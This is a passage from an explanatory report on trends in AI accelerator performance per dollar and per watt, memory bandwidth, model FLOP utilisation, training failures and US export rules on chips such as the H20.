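The final run is also only part of developing a model. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole project, including experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. If accelerators make up about half of the hardware cost, as in the final run, halving their price would save only 12–16% of the total. The staff figures are rough because they are based on the number of people credited in each paper and guesses about how much of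 their time went to the project. They also include pay in company shares. Without it, staff make up roughly a fifth to a third of the total.

### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI's current series measures the chips that buyers actually chose. It covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it divides their combined TPP (peak speed times bit length) by what buyers paid for them:

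performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

A chip's weight in the result is its share of spending, so a cheap chip that few people buy makes little difference. The best value in the data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, but the average purchase at the end of 2025 delivered 1.4 × 10^12.

From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar grew at a fitted rate of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles it every 1.7 years. This rate is in constant 2025 dollars. The rate in nominal dollars is 45%, which is lower because restating a 2023 chip's price in 2025 dollars raises that price and so increases the measured improvement. The nominal rate is the appropriate one for forecasts whose budgets include future inflation.

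The next table derives quarterly averages from Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance per dollar. An H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 has the value 1. In the first quarter of 2023, for example, buyers spent $0.76 billion on the A100 (value 0.63), $1.83 billion on the H100 (0.80) and $1.19 billion on other chips (1.28), so the average was:

(0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28) ÷ 3.78 ≈ 0.92

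| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 3.8 | – |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 7.7 | – |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 11.9 | – |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 15.5 | – |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 22.4 | – |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 26.9 | – |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 32.4 | – |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 38.5 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 42.0 | 47% |
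| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 42.9 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 50.9 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 60.1 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then grew about 100% a year while buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and growth nearly stopped in the last quarter, when most had already switched. No single year's growth was close to the 49% average. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

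Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a rate of 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the first quarter was unusually good for its time, with almost a third of spending going to chips other than the A100 and H100, including cheap TPUs. A trend fitted to twelve quarters is sensitive to such details, and these twelve include only one full change of chip generation. The interval of 36% to 66% describes the scatter around the fitted line and is little guide to whether or when the next generation will bring a similar jump.

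### New chips, old prices and 4-bit numbers

Almost all of the growth comes from changes in which chips people bought. If buyers had kept splitting their spending among chips as they did in early 2023, the average would have risen by about 15% over the whole period instead of 154%. About half of that 15% is inflation, and the rest comes from the H100, whose price Epoch AI lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. It uses a single price for every other chip, so the series misses discounts on ageing chips and probably shows too little growth between generations.

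Part of the shift is due to US export controls. In 2024 and early 2025, about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with them. The H20 delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Leaving it out would raise the average for the second quarter of 2024 from 0.98 to 1.05. When H20 sales collapsed later in 2025, the average rose without any improvement in the chips.

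Number formats matter most for training forecasts. More than half of spending in the last quarter went to the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip. Epoch AI's figures imply that its TPP is about 1.5 times that of the earlier GB200, which matches the gain from its faster FP4 mode. If the two chips are equally fast in longer formats, the GB300's performance per dollar for a developer who trains in FP8 or BF16 is only about 1.55, not 2.33. That is less than the GB200's 1.76, because the GB300 costs more. This correction alone lowers the average at the end of 2025 to 1.9 and the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

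### Why earlier estimates were lower

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated the trend from 470 GPUs and considered a doubling time below two years implausible. Its central estimate is now 1.7 years. The table compares the 2022 and 2023 estimates with the current one.

| Hardware | Period | Speed measured in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.46 years | 33% |
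| 57 GPUs with the best value in their month | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.95 years | 26% |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | FP32 | 2.07 years | 40% |
| 33 machine-learning accelerators | 2010–2023 | FP32 | 2.1 years | 39% |
| Average purchase among 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | TPP | 1.7 years | 49% |

The 2022 data consisted largely of ordinary graphics cards. GPUs used in machine learning seemed to improve faster, but Epoch AI suspected that this was partly because laboratories had grown richer and switched from mid-range cards to the best ones. It therefore preferred a doubling time of 2.5 years as its estimate of underlying progress. The current series has a similar weakness because it also depends on which hardware buyers choose.

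The older estimates use FP32 on ordinary arithmetic units, which excludes the gains from matrix units and shorter numbers. The choice of format can reverse a ranking. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best performance per dollar of any consumer card in FP32, but with 4-bit integers NVIDIA's RTX 4090 did about ten times better. TPP includes matrix units but counts only part of the gain from shorter formats. The 17-fold gain from the P100 to the H100 probably counts all of it. That figure implies that the H100 is about 100 times as fast as the P100, roughly twice the ratio TPP gives.

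The 2023 and current estimates use different methods, and their intervals overlap widely (1.6 to 2.9 years and 1.4 to 2.3 years), so they don't prove that progress has sped up. Epoch AI also compares two flagship chips about nine years apart. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, in 2025 dollars, and has about 200 times its performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar, or again about 49% a year. A rate near 49% therefore seems to describe NVIDIA's flagships over a longer period when speed is measured in TPP, though two chips are weak evidence. For a fixed number format, 30–40% a year is a better guide.

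### Sellers' margins

In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.38 times as much, and NVIDIA's GB300 2.33 times as much. Most of this gap comes from the prices. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. For a TPU, this is the cost of production plus Broadcom's margin. NVIDIA sells its chips to other companies, and its prices include its own, much larger margin.

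A B200, the standard Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to produce, by Epoch AI's estimate. A gross margin of 75–80% turns this into a price of $25,600 to $32,000:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At production cost, the B200 would have an index value of about 9, well above the TPU v6e. Outside customers can't buy either chip at that price. Google also adds its own margin when it rents out TPUs, which the index does not include.

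Cottier and colleagues faced the same problem when they estimated the cost of models trained on TPUs. They estimated that a TPU v4 cost $2,203 to manufacture and would have sold for $12,119 if priced like a comparable GPU. Lacking a better answer, they used the geometric mean, $5,176. Epoch AI's more recent sales data put Google's cost for the same chip at about $3,400. When Cottier and colleagues excluded models trained on TPUs, their estimate of annual growth in training costs rose from a factor of 2.4 to about 3.

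Because of this formula, a change in margins can look like technical progress. If NVIDIA lowered its margin from 80% to 75%, performance per dollar would rise by 25% with the same chips. A cut from 75% to 50% would halve its prices. Since NVIDIA's chips account for about 80% of spending, the index for the last quarter of 2025 would rise from 2.3 to 3.9, a larger increase than it normally has in a year. A shortage would have the opposite effect, because sellers could raise prices even as chips got faster.

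The index can also rise when in-house chips gain market share, even if every seller's margin stays the same. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, too late to appear in the price series. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers. If Epoch AI records those sales at market prices, the same chip will appear in the index with two different values.

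Even if every seller gave up its entire margin, performance per dollar would probably rise by less than a factor of four, and only once. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, while buyers in the sales series spent $196 billion, though the two figures cover somewhat different sets of chips.

### Performance per watt

FLOP/s per watt measures how much arithmetic a chip performs for the electrical power it uses. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit arithmetic.

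The power figure is usually the chip's *thermal design power*, the amount of heat its cooling system must be able to remove. A chip can briefly draw more power than this, but it draws less on average. Manufacturers also define thermal design power differently, so small differences between companies' chips mean little.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in performance per watt at roughly 40% a year, but the evidence is less consistent than for price. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives both 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but that doubling time implies only 29% a year. According to the same overview, the B200 of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which works out to 32% more each year. The 2023 study, which used FP32 and so ignored matrix units, found a doubling time of 3.0 years, or 26% a year. A rate of 30% to 40%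 a year seems reasonable for leading chips in the formats used for training.

A data centre needs much more power than its chips use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and includes the power for processors, network switches, cooling and voltage conversion. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. Its 200,000 chips had a combined 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the site needed about 300 megawatts, which gives 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt, half the efficiency of an H100 on its own. The chips' thermal design power adds up to about 140 megawatts, so the rest of the site uses more power than the chips do.

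Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of the ten leading systems at each date improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Nearly all of this came from better chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year, because *power usage effectiveness*, the total power supplied to the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, was already close to its ideal value of 1. However, Pilz and colleagues had to estimate the power of many systems by assuming that chips use a fixed share of the equipment's power, which would hide any progress in the rest of the equipment.

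Data from Pilz and colleagues also provide a check on the price trend. The peak 16-bit performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6. Hardware costs, including servers and networks, grew by a factor of 1.9 a year in constant dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about 32% a year (2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32), well below the 49% for chips alone and close to the older estimates for a fixed number format. The cost figures are rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of them to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

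### When power sets the limit

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but a developer can still run out of it. The number of chips a developer can use is the smaller of two numbers:

chips the budget allows = hardware budget ÷ cost per chip, including servers and network

chips the site allows = power available ÷ power per chip, including overhead

Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion and needs 300 megawatts of power, or about $23 of hardware per watt. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt site can run about $23 billion worth of hardware. A developer who bought $30 billion worth for that site would be unable to power about $7 billion of it. Paying more per kilowatt-hour may not help, because a new power plant or grid connection can take years to arrange.

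Which measure a forecaster needs depends on whether money or power is scarce. The size of a system grows with spending and performance per dollar if money is the limit, and with the power supply and performance per watt if power is. On a site whose power supply cannot grow, efficiency gains of 34% a year would double the available FLOP/s in about 2.4 years, no matter how cheap chips became. A developer there would also have good reason to buy a more efficient chip even if it offered no extra performance per dollar.

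Because the two kinds of efficiency have improved at similar rates, power needs have grown roughly in line with spending. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and their cost by a factor of 1.9. In an early 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales data, the ratio of power to price is also similar for individual NVIDIA chips, at 33 watts per $1,000 for the A100 and 28 for the H100. Amazon's Trainium2 draws 125 watts per $1,000, mostly because Amazon pays so little for it. A forecaster who converts chip spending into power demand therefore needs to know which company's chips are being bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total power draw of all the chips it tracks at over 10 gigawatts before overhead.

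If the trends continued until June 2030, the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues judged that companies could probably obtain the chips and the money, and that power would be the main obstacle. Power has not slowed the largest sites so far. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts in March 2025 would give about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and Epoch AI's dashboard for that month describes the largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt. In a separate Epoch AI series, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, slightly faster than the trend Pilz and colleagues found.

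Developers who cannot get enough power in one place can spread a training run over several sites. Each site then needs a smaller connection to the grid, but the chips have to exchange data over much longer distances.

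## Memory bandwidth and the share of peak performance achieved

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only while its memory supplies data as fast as its arithmetic units need it. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about 300 times as fast as its memory can supply them. Ordinary training compensates for this gap by using each number many times. Work that cannot reuse numbers this way runs at a small fraction of the peak, and training now includes some work of this kind.

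### The roofline model

*Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second that can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Most AI accelerators use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Whether bandwidth slows a computation down depends on its *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations it performs per byte moved:

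attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model because of the shape of its graph. Attainable speed rises in a straight line with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) states the same idea in terms of time. The running time is the longer of the time the arithmetic takes at peak speed and the time moving the data takes at full bandwidth.

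Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated where the two limits meet on an H100. In 8-bit formats the chip performs up to 10^15 multiply-accumulates (MAC) per second, and its memory moves 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second:

10^15 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 299 MAC per byte

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² bytes if each number takes up one byte. The intensity is therefore n/3 multiply-accumulates per byte, and it reaches the 299 that the H100 needs for peak performance when n is about 896. If n is half that, the H100 can reach at most half its peak. These figures assume that the chip reads each number from HBM only once. Real caches don't achieve this, so the matrices need to be larger in practice.

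In a language model, one of the two matrices holds parameters and the other holds the tokens that the chip is processing together. With M tokens and a parameter matrix with sides N and K:

arithmetic intensity at 8 bits = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

The smallest of the three dimensions matters most. The table applies the formula to an H100 and a parameter matrix with sides of 16,384.

| Tokens processed together | MAC per byte | Attainable share of peak |
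|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 11% |
| 256 | 248 | 83% |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 100% |

Pre-training usually matches the last row of the table, because the training text already exists and the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens at once to reach the same share of peak performance. If a router sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, each expert receives an average of one token in 32, so 8,192 tokens become 256 per expert and the attainable share drops to 83%. Experts also tend to have smaller matrices, which lowers the share further. Dividing matrices among more chips has a similar effect.

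Some steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, perform only a few operations per number and would run at a tiny share of peak performance on their own. Software can often combine them with a neighbouring matrix multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to write the intermediate result to memory and read it back.

### How fast bandwidth has grown

NVIDIA rates the memory of Rubin, its 2026 GPU, at 22 terabytes per second (TB/s). Rubin's dense FP8 peak is 17,500 TFLOP/s, or 8.75 × 10^15 MAC per second:

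8.75 × 10^15 ÷ (22 × 10^12) ≈ 398 MAC per byte

To keep Rubin busy at 8 bits, square matrices need sides of about 1,200, a third more than on the H100, but in 16-bit formats Rubin needs smaller ones than the H100. The next table gives the sides needed on four generations of NVIDIA GPUs, rounded to the nearest 50. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its 8-bit entry is for integers.

| GPU | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Side needed at 16 bits | Side needed at 8 bits |
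|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 2.0 | 450 | 450 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 900 | 900 |
| Blackwell | 8 | 950 | 950 |
| Rubin | 22 | 550 | 1,200 |

On the first three chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the arithmetic speed and halves the bytes to be moved, so the required size stays the same. On Rubin, arithmetic is 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16, but the bytes to be moved only halve, so the required size grows.

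Over a longer period, bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for FP32 speed. At those rates, bandwidth grows about 5-fold in ten years and FP32 speed about 20-fold. Engineers call this gap the *memory wall*, and it would look wider if the comparison used matrix units and shorter number formats.

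For the four GPUs in the table, by contrast, memory bandwidth grew as fast as 16-bit throughput. It rose elevenfold between the A100 and Rubin, doubling about every 20 months. Part of this growth came from building each GPU out of two pieces of silicon, with more memory around them. Throughput still outgrew bandwidth in the shorter formats, with Rubin's rated 4-bit throughput 112 times the A100's 16-bit throughput. But 4-bit numbers take fewer bytes, so Rubin's memory can deliver about 43 times as many of them per second as the A100's can deliver 16-bit numbers. Arithmetic therefore outgrew the supply of numbers by a factor of about 2.6.

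The industry's total memory bandwidth is growing much faster than bandwidth per chip, mostly because the number of chips is growing. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 can together move 70 million TB/s, and that this total has been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a range of 4.0 to 4.5. NVIDIA reports sales of the H100 and the H200, a version with faster memory, as one figure, so Epoch AI had to infer how quickly buyers switched from one to the other.

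### Generating text during training

After pre-training, developers improve a model's reasoning with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and a training step then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model has to write each answer one token at a time, because every token depends on the ones before it. For a single answer, the chip must read all the active parameters from memory to produce one token:

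time per token ≥ size of the active parameters in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

Reddi uses Llama 3 70B as an example. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes (GB) in a 16-bit format, more than the 80 GB of memory on one H100. Two H100s can read them in about 0.021 seconds, which allows 48 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this is 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the two chips' peak.

Generating many answers together raises the share of peak performance achieved, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them. But each answer needs its own cache of intermediate results, which attention reads for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, this cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token of text, or 10.5 GB for an answer of 32,000 tokens. Eight H100s have room for the parameters and about 40 such answers. When all 40 are near their full length, the chips must read about 560 GB to add one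 token to each. This takes 0.021 seconds, and the chips achieve only about 5% of their peak. A larger batch cannot raise this share because no more answers of this length fit in memory.

This changes what makes a chip good for training. Suppose that generation runs at 5% of peak and the training step at 40%, and that both process the same tokens. Generation requires 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the training step requires 6. Dividing each by its utilisation gives the chip time it takes:

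generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time

training step: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 units of time

Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but nearly three quarters of the time. Doubling the chip's peak FLOP/s would shorten the total from 55 units to 47.5, while doubling its memory bandwidth would shorten it to 35. An outsider who used the hardware method to estimate training compute, and assumed 40% utilisation throughout, would overestimate the FLOP by a factor of 2.75. The actual proportions vary widely with the length of the answers and how many of them the developer uses for training. Developers can also run the two phases on different chips and choose the chips for generation by their memory.

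Memory strongly affects how fast a chip generates text. The H200 has the same processor and peak FLOP/s as the H100, yet it generates text with Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times the H100's, so the rest of the gain probably comes from its larger memory, which has room for more answers at once.

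Memory size also mattered in SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, which compared two racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The GB300 rack has 1.5 times the FP4 throughput of the GB200 rack and costs 1.2 times as much to run, so if arithmetic were the only limit, its performance per dollar would be at most 1.25 times as high. The best measured result was 2.31 times as high. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the GB300's larger memory, which made it possible to divide the model among the chips more efficiently. The roofline model has no term for memory size, so it would not account for this effect.

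Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore proposed an index for Epoch AI that combines arithmetic with memory and communication between chips. The Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the workload behind the index, in which each request comes from an AI agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. A GB300 counts as 8 H200s on this index, although its 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times as high as an H200's. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 4.6 on the index between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6 in 8-bit operations.

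The index is a calculation, and a test with the language model Kimi K3 on GB300s reached only about half the predicted throughput. Its growth will probably slow, because Epoch AI expects a gain of 2.2 times per GPU from the GB300 to Rubin, compared with 8 times for the previous step. Results also depend on the workload. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks support up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 uses about twice the power of an H200, so Epoch AI's gain of 8 times per GPU corresponds to only about 4 times per megawatt. The benchmark NVIDIA used has much shorter texts, averaging 27,000 tokens, and NVIDIA quotes its best result.

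### Model FLOP utilisation

The roofline gives an upper limit for one computation. The utilisation of a whole training run, as used in the first section, is its *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU), which engineers calculate from the speed at which the run processes tokens:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The hypothetical run from the first section needs 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token (6 × 400 billion parameters) and processes about 1.7 million tokens per second:

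(1.7 × 10^6 × 2.4 × 10^12) ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) ≈ 40%

*Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. *Hardware FLOP utilisation* (HFU) also counts recomputation of the forward pass, so it is a third higher than MFU when the chips recompute the whole pass (8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6). Google reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% for PaLM, its 2022 language model.

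HFU can rise when training gets slower. Tao and colleagues measured a slowdown of a fifth with full recomputation. On a run that starts at 40% on both measures, that slowdown would lower MFU to 32%, but HFU would rise to about 43% because the chips do more arithmetic per token. MFU is therefore the better measure of training speed, and HFU is mainly useful for measuring how busy the chips are.

MFU also depends on how the developer counts attention. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so half of all possible comparisons are unnecessary, but some developers count them anyway. DeepSeek reported an MFU for DeepSeek-V3 of 38.9% without the unnecessary half and 43.7% with it, for the same run. The same choice would explain why the attention terms in the first section differ by a factor of two.

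### Published values and the choice of denominator

Epoch AI's 2023 study gives a range of 20–70% of peak for machine-learning training, compared with 5–20% for common supercomputing workloads. The table lists four large runs. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The percentages for Llama 4 Behemoth assume that Meta used H100s, since its announcement gave only the number of GPUs and their speed.

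| Model | Chips | Training format | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 46% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 380–430 | 38–43% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (reported in 2025) | 2,048 H800 | mostly FP8 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | about 32,000 GPUs | FP8 | 390 | 39% | 20% |

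Utilisation either stayed close to 40% or fell by half, depending on the last two columns. DeepSeek divided by the 16-bit peak even though its chips did most of the matrix arithmetic in FP8. This makes the result comparable with older runs, but it overstates how close the run came to the limit of the hardware. The 8-bit peak is too strict, because some operations still need longer formats. A fairer denominator would give each part of the work its own peak. If 80% of the FLOP were in FP8 and 20% in BF16, an H100 could reach at most:

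1 ÷ (0.8/1,980 + 0.2/990) = 1,650 TFLOP/s

DeepSeek-V3's 385 TFLOP/s would be 23% of that.

The FP8 runs in the table were no faster per chip than Llama 3.1, but they trained mixture-of-experts models, which place heavier demands on memory and communication, so the table doesn't rule out a benefit from FP8. A fairer comparison holds the model and the chips constant. SemiAnalysis's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) does this for a model the size of GPT-3, trained on H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. The speeds in the next table follow from SemiAnalysis's MFU figures and the chip's dense ratings.

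| Format | MFU, January 2024 | MFU, December 2024 | Useful TFLOP/s per chip, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% | 535 |
| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% | 782 |

Switching from BF16 to FP8 in December 2024 would have lowered MFU from 54% to 39.5% but made training 46% faster. MFU falls because the chip's peak performance doubles, while memory, communication and the operations that stay in BF16 speed up less. MFU can also fall while training gets faster when a developer buys newer chips or more of them. Engineers have measured this in moves from the A100 to the H100 and in growing clusters.

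The benchmark also shows that in 2024, better software made the same H100s about 1.6 times as fast in BF16 and 1.3 times as fast in FP8. A trend in peak FLOP/s does not include such gains, but they cannot continue for long because MFU cannot exceed 100%.

Forecasters can easily count the gain from shorter formats twice. If they take an MFU of 40% from a BF16 run and multiply it by the H100's 8-bit peak, they get 792 TFLOP/s, about twice what DeepSeek and Meta achieved. The choice of format matters even more on newer hardware. Tao and colleagues reported 858 TFLOP/s in 2026, which would be 34% of Blackwell's dense peak in 16-bit formats, 17% in FP8 and 9% in FP4. When the formats differ, useful FLOP/s per chip is easier to compare than MFU.

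### Time lost to failures

Developers usually measure MFU while training is running normally. The number then excludes time when the chips wait for a repair, restart after a crash or repeat steps that the crash erased. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, one about every three hours. It still reported that more than 90% of the time was effective training time. At an MFU of 41% and 90% effective time, utilisation over the whole period would be 37%:

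utilisation over the whole run = MFU while training × share of time spent on lasting progress

Reddi's model assumes that chips fail independently, so the average time between failures in a cluster is that of one chip divided by the number of chips. Meta's figures imply one interruption per chip about every six years. A cluster of 100,000 equally reliable chips would be interrupted every 30 minutes. If repairs and repeated work take 15 minutes per interruption, Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips would lose about 7% of its time and the larger cluster a third. Larger clusters therefore need faster recovery or more reliable parts. Developers can also save the state of the model more often, which reduces repeated work but itself takes time.

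New hardware tends to have more of these problems. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that nobody was yet training frontier models on GB200 racks because they were unreliable and their software was immature. A GB200 rack had to be 1.6 times as fast as the same number of H100s to cost the same per unit of work. The rated gain of 2.5 times in 16-bit formats would have more than covered that if the racks had run reliably.

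A company that owns many machines can waste much of their capacity even if individual runs have excellent MFU, for example when chips sit idle between jobs. Reddi points to ML Productivity Goodput, a measure that Wongpanich and colleagues developed for large clusters of TPUs. It multiplies the share of time in which jobs have the chips they need, the share of that time in which they make lasting progress, and the efficiency of the program while it runs.

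### The H20 and the export rules

NVIDIA slowed down the H20 to comply with US export controls, which at the time mainly limited total processing performance (TPP) and did not limit memory bandwidth. The H20's dense 16-bit peak is 148 TFLOP/s, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s. At 8 bits, multiplying square matrices with sides of about 110 is enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. The H20 is therefore poor for pre-training but good for generating text.

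In the reinforcement-learning example, if utilisation stayed at 40%, replacing the H100 with an H20 would lengthen the training step from 15 units of time to 100. It would also shorten generation from 40 units to about 34. The H20 would therefore do the whole job at about 41% of the H100's speed, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. As text generation becomes a larger part of training, a limit on TPP alone restricts training less than it appears to.

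The US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, and extended the requirement to chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. In January 2026, BIS added a memory bandwidth limit to its rules for exports to China. Exporters can now apply for case-by-case approval if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total external memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Blackwell exceeds both limits. The bandwidth limit matters because a chip like the H20 with even faster memory could have a very low TPP and still generate text as fast as Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, the rule also caps exports of H200s to China at half the number sold in the United States.

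ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, suggested capping China's AI computing power at 10% of the American total, with memory and network bandwidth included in the calculation. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100s, but argues that such a total is an incomplete measure. It considers Huawei's Ascend 910C slightly worse than the H20 for training. The 910C's rated 16-bit throughput is about five times the H20's, so this can be true only if weaker software, reliability or communication cancels out most of that advantage.

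### Chips with on-chip memory

A few chips avoid the bottleneck of external memory by storing the model in *SRAM*, fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists two of these designs, from Groq and Cerebras, among those in wide use. Groq's first chip had no HBM. Its SRAM moved 80 TB/s, 24 times the bandwidth of an H100's memory, and its arithmetic units needed only about 5 MAC per byte to stay busy at 8 bits. The chip could therefore run close to its peak while processing only a few tokens at a time.

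The drawback is that SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than DRAM. Groq's first chip stored 230 megabytes, so holding just the parameters of a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would have taken more than 300 chips, compared with a single H100. With so many chips, the limits are the amount of memory on each chip and the links between chips.

Cerebras builds a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM in its third generation. A model in training can still be too large for that, since the chip also has to store intermediate results. In that case, Cerebras keeps the parameters in separate machines and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. In Reddi's model of this method, each layer takes as long as its transfer or its arithmetic, whichever is longer. External bandwidth therefore matters again, but the wafer uses each parameter for a whole batch of tokens once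 it arrives.

External memory bandwidth is the wrong measure for Groq's and Cerebras's designs. Epoch AI's bandwidth total leaves out both companies. Under the export rule, which counts only external memory, Groq's first chip has a bandwidth of zero and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,000, well within the limits on both.

### An earlier measure of communication

Supercomputer researchers were looking for a measure that depended on moving data instead of arithmetic long before the current concern with memory bandwidth. Since 2010, the Graph500 ranking has measured computers in *traversed edges per second* (TEPS). The computer receives a huge network of points and connecting lines, or edges, and must find paths from one point to all the others. It does almost no arithmetic, but each edge may lead to a different part of memory or to another machine.

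The research group AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS) to compare computers with the brain, reasoning that communication might limit both more than arithmetic does. It counted each signal passing through a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100s reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS in the Graph500 test, near the upper end of that range.

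Traversed edges per second (TEPS) never became a common measure for AI hardware. The test follows single edges in a graph in an unpredictable order, while training moves large blocks of numbers in an order known in advance, so a network or memory system can be good at one and poor at the other. More useful measures for training are how much data the chips must exchange in each step and how much of that exchange they can complete while the arithmetic continues.

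## Dividing a training run among many accelerators

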